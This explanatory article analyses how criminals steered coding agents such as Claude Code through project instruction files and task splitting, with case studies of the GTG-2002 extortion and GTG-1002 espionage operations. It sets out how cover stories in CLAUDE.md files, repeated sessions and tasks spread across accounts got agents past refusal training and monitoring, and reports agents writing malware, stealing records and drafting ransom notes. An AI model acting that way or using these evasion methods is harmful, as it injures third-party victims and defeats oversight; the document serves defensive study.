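# Criminal use of coding agents steered by project instruction files

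## How a coding agent gets its instructions and how it learns to refuse

A coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files and runs commands on a computer to finish a task. Two examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Programmers mostly use them to fix bugs, write tests and do routine software maintenance. Since 2025, criminals and state-linked groups have also used them to break into organisations. Both companies train their models to refuse such work, so every successful case raises the question of how the request got past that training.

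Some of the attackers wrote their aims and ways of working into a project instruction file, a text file that the agent loads automatically as standing guidance. Others used task splitting, dividing a harmful project into smaller tasks that each look legitimate alone. Either method can include a cover story, a false account of who the user is and why the work is allowed. The usual story is that the user is running a penetration test, an attack on a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The text the model receives before it picks its next step helps explain why any of this might work.

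### The loop

A chatbot replies to a message directly, while an agent can run tools in a loop before it replies. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request and everything else it should read. The model returns either a text answer or a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to open. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

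In a small example from Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop*, the user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, opens the faulty file and the test file, makes an edit, and runs the tests again to find that they pass. After these five tool calls, it answers the user's one-sentence request with a one-sentence report. Bigger jobs take dozens of calls, and Bolin (2026) mentions in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that there could be hundreds before control returns to the user.

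The model retains nothing between passes, so the harness must send it everything it needs. Bolin explains that Codex resends the full conversation with every request. The model therefore receives the standing instructions, the typed request and all the results so far at each pass, and it could stop at any of them. Anthropic lists a refusal by the model among the reasons a run can end. A session with fifty tool calls gives the model about fifty chances to detect that the work is harmful, usually with more evidence each time, while a chatbot that answers a single question has only one chance.

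### What fills the context

The text a model reads in one pass is its context, and the context window is the maximum amount it can read. The context begins with the system prompt, in which the vendor sets out how the model should behave and use its tools. Project instruction files come next. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and Codex for AGENTS.md, but the convention has spread across vendors. GitHub's coding agent accepts both, plus the equivalent file for Google's Gemini, according to the company's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). Anthropic has since let Claude Code read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. A user can therefore reuse the same file in different products with little or no rewriting.

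Skills are reusable folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that the model sees a short description of each skill from the start of the session. The full instructions load only when the model or the user invokes the skill, and they then stay in the context. Codex works similarly, and OpenAI's *Customization* notes that the agent can choose a skill on its own from the description. A skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking permission while the skill is active.

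An agent or its user can also save facts and instructions for later sessions in memory files. Claude Code's version is on by default on a user's own machine. The model keeps notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections, ongoing work and where to find things. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever limit comes first, into every new session, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. The notes stay on disk until the user or the model deletes them, so a project can resume without anyone explaining it again.

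The rest is typed messages and tool results, and the results usually take up far more space. When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, a step both vendors call compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step. But Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md at the root of the project from disk and restores it in full. The user can also add a passage to that file about what the summary should keep.

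In a long session, a user might state a purpose in the chat and the model might object, leading them to argue about whether it should follow the written instructions. After compaction, only a line or two of that exchange may remain, while the project file returns word for word.

### When the file loads, where it sits and how strongly it binds

At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the directory where the user launches it and in every directory above. It loads those in lower directories when the model opens a file there. The user doesn't have to mention or attach these files. An Anthropic help page compares CLAUDE.md to the briefing a capable new teammate gets on a first morning. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads its files once per run, before it does any work, and joins them in order from the project's root down to the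 current directory.

Neither product requires a short file. Codex stops adding text at 32 kibibytes by default, roughly five thousand words of English, but the user can raise the limit. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, saying that longer files make Claude less likely to follow the instructions, but Claude Code loads a file of up to 4 mebibytes in full at launch.

The file's position in the context matters more for refusal than its length. In Claude Code, its content arrives as a user message directly after the system prompt. Codex gives each piece of text a role to show how much weight the model should give it, and Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gathers what he calls "user instructions" from several sources and adds them under the user role, followed by a note about the working directory and then the message the user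 typed. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a secondary account, describes the same order, with the typed request at the bottom of a much larger prompt and the contents of AGENTS.md above it.

So in both products the file reaches the model with the same formal standing as the chat turn (a single message the user types and the model's reply to it). That standing gives the model no reason to examine one less closely than the other. If models do treat them differently, the difference has to come from training.

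The vendors differ in how firmly they say the model should follow the file. Anthropic calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't promise strict compliance. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick either. Companies that want a firm rule should put it in the settings, which the harness enforces whatever the model does. The wording for Codex is firmer, at least in *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, a copy of prompt text that is hosted outside OpenAI and may not match what the company now ships. In that text, the model "must obey" the instructions in any AGENTS.md that covers a file it changes, but direct instructions from the system, developer or user take precedence.

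Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its own Codex users, distinguishes hard limits on what the program can do from natural-language controls such as AGENTS.md and skills. Natural-language instructions can influence a model but cannot force it to comply, so a model that read a criminal's project file and refused to continue would be behaving consistently with the documentation.

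### A harmless session

How much of a request can live outside the words the user types? Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates an ordinary session with representative token counts (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The user wants to repair a login fault and types a single sentence about it. By then the model has this in front of it:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Tokens |
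|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic | 4,200 |
| Memory file | The model, in earlier sessions | 680 |
| Notes on the computer and directory | Claude Code | 280 |
| Names of connected outside tools | Claude Code, from the user's setup | 120 |
| Skill descriptions | Whoever wrote the skills | 450 |
| Personal CLAUDE.md | The user | 320 |
| Project CLAUDE.md | The user or the user's team | 1,800 |
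| Typed request | The user | 45 |

The rows above the last one total 7,850 tokens, about 174 times the length of the request. The two CLAUDE.md files alone are 47 times as long as the request. None of the startup text appears in the user's terminal.

The user's typed sentence describes only a symptom. The model uses the project file and its own reading to find out which files matter, which commands build the project and what conventions a fix should follow. When it opens the login code, two more sets of rules load automatically because they apply to those files. It finds the cause, edits the code, adds a test and runs the test suite. By the time it reports back, the session has used close to 20,000 tokens, and the user's sentence accounts for roughly 0.25% of them.

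Later the user types the name of a skill as a command. This loads 620 tokens of instructions for staging, committing and uploading the changes, and the model carries them out. Somebody who read only the chat would see the command's name but not the procedure behind it. Project instructions can also change the meaning of an ordinary request in less obvious ways. In a sample project in OpenAI's guide, a rule for the payments directory replaces the usual test command with a different one, so "Run the tests" means something different there than elsewhere in the project.

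The simulated user also asks for some research by a sub-agent. In this arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands out parts of it to sub-agents. The sub-agent in the example gets its own copy of the project file (1,800 tokens) and a 120-token task written by the orchestrator, but not the conversation. It reads 6,100 tokens of code and sends back 420 tokens of findings. The orchestrator sees only those findings and a line or two of usage data. Anthropic adds that two of the built-in sub-agents skip even the project file to save space. Limiting context this way is sensible for ordinary programming, but a sub-agent may have to judge a task with very little idea of what the task is for.

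### Refusal training and the chat-turn hypothesis

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. It develops a settled habit of declining harmful requests only later, in a stage called refusal training.

The simplest version uses examples. People, or other models, write harmful requests paired with good refusals, along with harmless requests paired with useful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. A further stage uses preferences. An evaluator compares two replies, A and B, to the same prompt x, and developers fit a scoring function r, called a reward model, to many such comparisons. In the standard form the probability that A beats B is

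P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

so a bigger gap in score means a more confident preference. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards replies that score well. Some methods drop the separate reward model, and some use a written set of principles in place of case-by-case human taste. OpenAI trains its models towards one such document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and preventing serious harm to users or others is among its stated goals.

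All these methods train the model using pairs of prompts and replies, so what it learns about refusing depends on what the prompts look like. Suppose that nearly every harmful prompt in the data is a single chat request whose wording makes the harm plain. The model could then score equally well with the rule "refuse when the latest message looks harmful" or the rule "refuse when anything in the context shows that the work is harmful", because in a one-message conversation the latest message is the whole context, apart from any system prompt. The rules lead to different behavior only in something like an agent session, where the latest message may be bland and the evidence may be in a file from the start of the session or in the output of the fortieth command.

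The chat-turn hypothesis is that refusal training built mainly from single chat requests has taught models to judge the typed message more than the whole context. This is somewhat plausible, because judging the typed message is simpler than judging the whole context, and it would explain why attackers put their aims in files. But the premise is hard to check, because the labs don't publish the full training data of their current models. They have also had strong reason to add agent sessions to that data since they began selling agents, so the hypothesis could hold for a 2025 model and fail for its successor.

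There are other explanations for the same break-ins, and they would call for different remedies.

One alternative explanation is that the model does weigh the project file but treats its claims as true. A file can claim that the work is authorised penetration testing, which is a real profession, and the model has no easy way to check whether a contract exists. If this explanation is right, a cover story should work about as well typed into the chat as written in the file. The chat-turn hypothesis instead predicts that the model will refuse the same harmful instruction more often in the chat than in the file.

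Another possible explanation is obedience. Vendors want agents to follow project files reliably, and a model trained heavily to do that may keep following a file even when it has recognized what the file contains. If so, such a file should raise compliance even when the typed request is openly harmful, which the chat-turn hypothesis alone does not predict.

Task splitting raises a different difficulty. If an attacker divides the work finely enough and gives each piece to a separate session or sub-agent, no single context may contain evidence of harm, and even a model that took full account of every token would still comply. Such cases reveal little about whether the model neglects its instruction files, but they suggest that better refusal training will not be enough.

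Real intrusions provide only weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. An attacker whose first message the model refused is less likely to appear in a published case study, and the details mostly come from vendors and security firms that have their own reasons for choosing what to release. Experiments that place the harmful text in different locations and measure refusal rates are a cleaner test. The cases can show what kind of text attackers used, where they put it, and whether the model ever refused.

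### The difference from prompt injection

Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection, a different attack that also involves hostile text in files. An outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the aim as getting the model to "do something the user did not ask for". The user is usually the victim and doesn't control the source of the text.

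The natural defence is to rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns each instruction an authority level, and the model resolves conflicts by following the higher one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's passwords, the model should treat the order as information about the page and continue with the user's task. Similarly, when a project's instruction file pulls in text from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user to approve it first, to guard against files that other people have added to a shared project. Personal instruction files mostly skip that check because, as Anthropic puts it, they are "files you wrote yourself".

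In this kind of misuse, the attacker writes the instruction file. In the 2025 extortion case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), for instance, the criminal supplied the CLAUDE.md. The model correctly recognises the instructions as the user's, and a rule that ranks the user above outside text directs it to follow them. The victim, a company or public body, has no place in the ranking. Any of the victim's text that reaches the model, such as a warning banner on a hospital's server, arrives as a tool result, which is untrusted data and ranks below the attacker's file, at the bottom.

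Approval prompts fail for the same reason, because the user who approves or rejects each action wants the break-in to succeed. The remaining safeguard inside the model is the instruction ranking, which places the vendor's prohibitions above anything a user writes. Those prohibitions protect third parties only if the model recognises that they would be harmed, even when the only sign is in a project file or a command's output.

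## Data extortion run from a CLAUDE.md file, 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though a few demands were higher. The operator kept standing instructions for the agent in a CLAUDE.md file, so the case is directly relevant to whether such a file can get a model to do harmful work despite its refusal training.

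Some basic facts are uncertain. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, and Anthropic identified it in June, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The month in the August account may be only the period over which Anthropic counted victims. Seventeen victims would mean a new one about every two days over one month, or about every five days over three. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thought the culprit was an individual outside the United States. It remains unclear how many victims paid, or how much.

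Anthropic classified the case as "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. It plays on "vibe coding", in which someone asks a model for software in plain language and gives little attention to the code. Anthropic uses "vibe hacking" for coding agents that carry out operations on a victim's network, whereas earlier chatbots only gave advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how the criminal underground has taken up AI, calls the term misleading because most of what the model does is fairly basic programming. That objection fits the forum users in the study better than it fits GTG-2002, whose agent worked with stolen passwords inside live networks. The word "vibe" seems more doubtful here, because the operator gave the agent a written method. That seems closer to what the study calls "vibe engineering", in which an experienced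 user knows where the work should go and directs the model much as a manager would.

### From the first scan to the ransom note

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases and describes the AI's role in each. It does not do the same for the human operator, so readers have to infer most of what the operator did.

The agent first looked for ways in by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to log in remotely, and wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic mentions high success rates but gives no number. The targeting was opportunistic, so an organisation could become a victim simply because its equipment was exposed. The operator had prepared the machine, which ran Kali Linux (a version of Linux with security-testing tools included), and had supplied the CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic says the AI also made decisions about targeting,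 but doesn't say who made the final decision on which network to enter.

Once inside the victim's network, the agent mapped it, identified the most important servers and extracted login credentials. It also advised on gaining higher privileges and moving between machines (lateral movement). Anthropic describes this phase as real-time assistance and guidance during live intrusions, wording that suggests a person was reading the agent's output and choosing what to try.

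In the third phase, the agent worked on malware. It altered an existing tool so that Windows' built-in antivirus would miss it, wrote new code to do the same job, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it came up with others. Anthropic doesn't specify whether information about the failures came from a command's output or from the operator.

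The agent then stole thousands of individual records and organised them by what they might be worth. The records included social security numbers, bank details and patient information. It also took documents covered by US arms-export rules. Anthropic says the agent helped decide which data to take.

In the last phase the agent read the victims' financial data to work out how much each could pay. It wrote ransom notes that included exact financial figures, employee counts and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes appeared on victims' machines at startup and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew with delay. The agent also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which listed other ways to make money from the stolen data, such as selling it to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it. The operator relied on the threat of publication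 and encrypted nothing, unlike a traditional ransomware gang. Collecting the money was presumably the operator's job, though Anthropic doesn't describe any negotiation or payment.

Accounts differ on how much the agent did on its own. In August, Klein told The Verge, in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and that the intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs. Klein was contrasting the agent with chatbots that only advised, while Anthropic was contrasting the operation with GTG-1002, an espionage campaign it presented as far more autonomous. Both statements can be true if the agent did most of the hands-on work while a person told it when to start and what to do next.

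A person who directs every stage has to type many messages, and each one might reveal to the model what the person wants. If the November description is right, the operator's purpose was less likely to be hidden in the CLAUDE.md file alone.

### What the CLAUDE.md file held

Neither the real CLAUDE.md file nor the session logs are public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) prints simulated versions of the file, a session summary and the agent's later output, with bracketed descriptions in place of most of the detail. According to its captions, Anthropic's threat intelligence team created the ransom guidance and the ransom note for research and demonstration, and wrote the note after analysing files from the real operation. The simulations are therefore reasonable evidence of the kinds of text involved, but not of the exact wording. Anthropic's own description of the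 real file is more reliable.

Together, the prose and the simulation show roughly four kinds of content. The last column compares each with what an honest penetration tester might write.

| Kind of content | What it covered | In an honest tester's file? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story | A claim to be testing network security under official support contracts | Yes, probably with a named client |
| Working methods | Instructions for successive stages of an intrusion, and a seven-step checklist for each new network | Yes |
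| Choice of targets | A framework for deciding which targets come first | Yes for machines on a client's network, no for a list of organisations |
| Language and record-keeping | Replies in Russian, retained context, logs of the work, few new files | Yes |

Most of this would look ordinary in a security firm, because the outline consists mainly of working methods that honest and criminal users share. Testers write down their methods, and those who imitate real attackers try to stay unnoticed, so even the simulated file's emphasis on stealth is little evidence of criminal intent. The request for Russian is not evidence of it either.

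The owner's permission for a penetration test normally names the systems the tester may touch and those that are off limits. The simulated file has no heading for either, and this apparent omission might have made a careful reader suspicious. The real file may have had one that Anthropic cut, or the operator may never have thought the model would require one.

Anthropic's description of the file mentions rules for choosing targets, but the printed outline has no section on picking victims. The closest match is a set of instructions for finding administrators and other accounts on a network the agent has already entered. "Target" could therefore mean a valuable machine or a vulnerable company. If it meant a company, the rules were evidence against the file's own cover story, because a contractor works for a client and doesn't rank strangers by how attractive they are to attack.

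The file's seven-step method, which runs from reconnaissance to keeping long-term access, suggests that the operator already had hacking experience. This evidence is weaker if the agent helped write the file. CPO Magazine reports that the attacker compiled it "using Claude Code", but Anthropic says only that the actor provided it. GTG-2002 is a poor example of the claim in Anthropic's report that AI lets people with few technical skills run complex operations, because Anthropic calls this operator sophisticated. Klein likewise told The Verge that one sophisticated person could now do what had taken a team.

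### What the operator gained from a file that persists

Because the cover story was already in the file, the operator didn't have to repeat it for every victim. Anthropic says the structure let the agent standardise its attack patterns and still adapt to different organisations and defences. Programming teams get much the same benefit from a CLAUDE.md. The agent follows the same steps in the same order on the seventeenth network as on the first, even if the user is tired or in a hurry.

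With the method in one file and the results in others, a new session could also continue where an old one had stopped. Anthropic describes the agent tracking compromised credentials as it moved through networks, and the simulated file includes an instruction to maintain logs. Compaction would have mattered less too, since it leaves the project file intact.

For refusal, the useful property is that the file outlasts the model's objections. If the model declines to go on, its reasons are part of that session's conversation. A new session begins with the cover story in place and, unless something saved the refusal in a memory file, without the refusal. Suppose the model refuses a certain opening with probability p each time and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

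1 − pⁿ

so a model that refuses nine times out of ten will let through at least one of ten attempts with a probability of about 65%. Nothing Anthropic published shows that this operator worked that way. The same arithmetic also applies to a paragraph pasted into the chat, so what the file saves is mostly effort.

### Persistent context and preferential guide

Anthropic's descriptions of the file seem to conflict. In the technical discussion, it says the file provided "persistent context for every interaction", but in the key findings it calls the file "simply a preferential guide". Readers could therefore quote Anthropic either to blame the file for the break-ins or to argue that it was incidental.

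The phrases describe different things, though. The first is about when the text was present, which was always. The second comes from a sentence about autonomy, where Anthropic's point is that the file did not script the operation and that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions. CPO Magazine also understood the file as a guide, not a comprehensive set of rules. Most project files are likewise present in every session but leave most decisions open.

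Neither phrase is about refusal, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the file was what got the model to comply. One possible explanation is that the model believed the file's cover story, which said the work was authorised. This is believable for the early phases, because testers under contract also scan systems, collect credentials and move between machines. Some tests of a company's defences even include disguising malware.

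The claim of a support contract stops being believable at the ransom note, because no such contract covers working out how much a hospital can pay to keep its patients' records private. The agent also planned how to sell real people's data if the victim refused to pay. That has no purpose in an exercise, even though companies do rehearse extortion attacks and a model might conceivably take a single ransom note for part of one. Anthropic states directly that Claude produced the notes and the profit plans, so this argument doesn't depend on the simulations.

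The user's aims listed in the simulated session summary include breaching a company with access details the user supplied, stealing confidential records, turning the access into money through cryptocurrency or the black market, setting up anonymous channels for extortion, and then moving on to the next victim. The layout resembles the summary Claude Code writes when it compacts a long conversation. If that is what it represents, the model had stated its user's criminal purpose plainly and then kept working with that statement in its context.

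A second simulated summary describes the main work as a "security assessment" of a government financial institution, but gives the ultimate goal as demonstrating a complete compromise for extortion. If real sessions were at all similar, the language of testing had become a habit and no longer hid the criminal purpose.

The simulated CLAUDE.md has no section on ransoms, payment or selling data, so obedience to the project file may not explain why the agent complied at the end. If the real file was similar, the request for a ransom note came from somewhere else, and the operator may have typed it. In that case, the model accepted an openly harmful request in a chat turn, the kind that refusal training is supposed to handle best, and the chat-turn hypothesis would explain little about why it complied.

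Or perhaps the operator typed only short, bland messages, and the extortion goal came from other text, such as a summary or a second file. That would fit the chat-turn hypothesis well. A long run of earlier compliance may also have made the next step easier, because by then the context was full of the model's own work on the same intrusion and the ransom note was its natural continuation. Anthropic's account contains nothing that would distinguish this explanation from the others.

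According to a bracketed line in the session summary, the actor "bypassed safety measures and disabled confirmations". The confirmations are probably the approval prompts, which were no real obstacle to this user. The "safety measures" could be the same prompts, or they could be the model's refusals, which the actor got around with a separate technique. Klein told the press that determined actors sometimes evade Anthropic's systems through "sophisticated techniques", which is consistent with either reading. If the actor did use a separate technique, the CLAUDE.md file might have had little to do with getting past refusals.

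It seems safe to conclude only that a standing cover story could have made the model more willing to help with the first phases, and that something else is needed to explain why it helped with the last.

### What Anthropic did not publish

The most useful missing number is how often the model refused, which can't be inferred from the count of seventeen victims. If the model refused nine out of ten requests for a ransom note and the operator kept trying, the operator would have succeeded through persistence, and limits on repeated attempts would be a sensible remedy. If it never refused, its training had almost no effect in this kind of session, and the remedy would have to start with the training.

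Anthropic describes the file's contents and the agent's output in some detail, but it also leaves out almost all of the operator's typed messages, the part of the conversation most relevant to the chat-turn hypothesis. Even a rough description of them would help, such as whether they usually named the criminal purpose or only the next technical step. The session summary lists what the user wanted but doesn't show whether those aims came from one message, many messages, or the model's own inference.

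Anthropic did not publish a comparison of refusal rates for the same text placed in the CLAUDE.md file and in the chat. It could have run this test, because it had the real file or enough of it to write a simulation, and it may have done so privately.

Anthropic's account of the case names Claude Code but not the model version. The model inside Claude Code changes every few months, so any evidence the case gives about refusals applies to an unspecified model from mid-2025. Anthropic also doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the accounts. The time between the first malicious session and the ban would show how much damage an operator could do before anyone noticed, but the public figures suggest only that it was long enough to put at least 17 organisations at risk.

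### The response, and what outsiders made of it

Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It also started work on a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method to its normal enforcement, and shared technical indicators of the attack with partners and the authorities. These measures are meant to find misuse and stop the account behind it. Anthropic says only in general terms how it addressed the model's own behaviour, stating that it had incorporated the case into its broader set of controls.

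There has been little outside assessment of the case, and it relies on Anthropic's account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, repeats press coverage of Anthropic's report. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's summary at length but added no evidence of his own. He called what it described "scary" and a significant improvement on what had been possible a few years earlier. One reader replied that AI vendors are known to exaggerate the danger of their products, and that Anthropic had been vague about what the agent did.

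Hughes and colleagues make a similar but better-supported complaint. They argue that case studies from security vendors are far from objective primary data, because the companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and they note that AI companies and security vendors generally don't release the data behind their reports. This is a good reason to discount phrases such as "unprecedented" in Anthropic's account, but a weaker reason to doubt the core of the story. As another of Schneier's readers pointed out, a company that admits its product wrote ransom notes to healthcare providers is also publicizing a failure of its safeguards.

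The study's own findings concern how common such cases are. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels, and found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled users were getting help with generic programming, while low-skilled ones mostly found ready-made scripts more useful. It also found encouraging evidence that the models' guardrails were having a real effect. The study deliberately excludes serious organised crime and state groups, and it would also miss a lone extortionist who never discussed his methods on a forum. According to the study, observed cases of vibe hacking are almost always linked to states, which would make GTG-2002 an exception.

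Anthropic's later figures also suggest that this kind of hands-on intrusion was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used a model for lateral movement inside a network. Far more wanted help writing malware. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the shares may not hold for misuse in general. In August 2025 Anthropic had predicted that operations like GTG-2002 would become more common, and the later data give this some support. The share of accounts that the company scored as medium risk or higher rose from about a third in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may account for part of the rise.

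## Espionage split into routine-looking tasks, 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It estimated that Claude Code had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning scanning networks, breaking into them and sorting through their contents.

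GTG-2002, the extortionist caught earlier that summer, kept a cover story in a project file and directed the agent through each intrusion. GTG-1002 wrote software to do much of the directing, and Claude received the work in small pieces. Anthropic mentions carefully written prompts and personas but no project instruction file, so the GTG-1002 case is weak evidence on whether models neglect such files and is more relevant to task splitting.

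Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress more detail under oath in December. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then spent ten days investigating how far the operation reached. During that time, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

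### Orchestrator, sub-agents and tool servers

A person started each campaign by entering a target. The attackers' framework, a program they had built around Claude Code, then had Claude start reconnaissance on several targets at once. According to Anthropic, an orchestrator divided each attack into "discrete technical tasks" and gave them to Claude sub-agents. A task could be scanning a system for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked, or extracting data.

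These tasks resemble the tickets in a software team's work queue, although Anthropic doesn't make that comparison. A ticket describes one job in enough detail to do it, but often leaves out the reason for it. A programmer asked to check whether some logins still work will normally do so without asking why. Vendors sell coding agents for this sort of work, so a harmful task written as a ticket looks like ordinary use of the product.

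The attackers gave the sub-agents tools through servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to outside software. One server ran commands on remote machines set up for penetration testing, and another controlled a web browser. Others analysed code, tested for vulnerabilities or confirmed that an exploit had worked. Most of the programs behind these servers were open-source tools that legitimate testers also use. The group focused its own development mainly on connecting them.

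Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured text files listing the services it had found, the credentials and data it had collected, and how far the attack had got. These files allowed a different operator to take over, or the framework to resume after an interruption. Anthropic also found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### Where people stepped in

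The framework stopped at certain points and waited for a person to approve the next step.

| Stage | What the agent had done | What the person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Which organisation to target |
| Before the break-in | Mapped the systems, found a weakness, and written and tested an exploit | Whether to go ahead |
| Inside the network | Collected credentials and worked out where they gave access | Whether to use them to go further |
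| Before taking data out | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep |

In its shorter post on the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report includes two timed examples. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the agent worked on a database for two to six hours, and the person worked for five to twenty minutes.

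These figures exclude the work of building the framework, which Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the hardest part of the system and the one that needed the most human work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he described an operator who entered a target, clicked a button, and then had to review Claude's findings before the next step could begin. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but said the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic".

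Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models requested approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. Like ordinary approval prompts, these requests did not protect the victims, because the attackers answered them. Asking for approval would be good behaviour in a real penetration test, but here the pause mostly gave the attackers a chance to discard bad leads.

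### Why checking one task at a time fails

A check on a single request can use only what that request contains. If many honest users send the same request, its contents give only weak grounds for suspicion, even when interpreted perfectly.

Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to send each task. Before any task arrives, the odds that a user is malicious are 1 to 999. Each task multiplies those odds by 1.5, so after n tasks the probability is

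P(malicious) = 1.5ⁿ / (1.5ⁿ + 999)

| Tasks seen together | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 77% |

Someone who sees all 20 tasks together has good reason to investigate. But if 20 separate instances of the model each see one task, the probability that the user is malicious is only 0.15% on the evidence each instance has. A check that refused tasks at that level would turn away about 666 honest users for every malicious one. A model that goes ahead with such a task is therefore deciding reasonably on the evidence it has, and training it to read the task more carefully would not change that.

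Representative Seth Magaziner suggested at the December hearing that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately, but security staff routinely make such requests. A flag might still be useful if it were only added to a running record of the user's activity, where it would inform a judgement about all 20 tasks.

The figure of 77% depends on the tasks being independent among both malicious and honest users, so that within each group, sending one task doesn't change the chance of sending the next. In practice, someone who asks for a network scan is more likely to ask for a password check next, whether they are a criminal or a contractor, so the second request adds less evidence than an independent one would. If 20 tasks carry only as much information as five independent ones, the probability falls to 0.75%.

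Penetration testers are the hardest honest users to distinguish from attackers. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, and 1 honest user in 100 is a tester who sends exactly the same tasks as an attacker. Among 1,000 users there are then about ten testers and one attacker, so no number of these tasks could raise the probability that a user is an attacker above about 9%. Raising it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

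Attackers can also choose more routine tasks. If a malicious user is only 1.1 times as likely as a legitimate one to request each task, the probability that the user is malicious is still below 0.7% after 20 tasks.

Tasks that look routine separately can be suspicious in combination. Creating an account and copying a database are both ordinary, but doing them on another organisation's server with a password the agent has just found there is far more suspicious than the separate tasks would suggest.

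None of this can help unless somebody knows that the 20 tasks belong together, and GTG-1002 made that difficult. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers ran many accounts, each using separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets, and sent their traffic through a network that hid its origin. In the invented example, spreading the 20 tasks evenly over four accounts would leave each account at 0.75%.

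The September attack fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic says that sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the tasks looked suspicious together even though they had not individually. Monitoring across sessions aims to detect such activity sooner, and experiments on task splitting measure how much harm gets through without that monitoring.

### Which instance could have known what

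Anthropic says the attackers got Claude to carry out parts of the attack "without access to the broader malicious context". It also says the framework used Claude to divide the attacks into tasks, and that Claude kept its operational context across sessions lasting several days. These statements are hard to reconcile, because dividing an attack into tasks requires knowing what the attack is.

They would be compatible if the statement about missing context applied only to the sub-agents. One instance of Claude would then have been the orchestrator, with the plan in its context, while others carried out tasks with little context. In its letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) read the report roughly this way, describing Claude as both the orchestrator and the execution engine.

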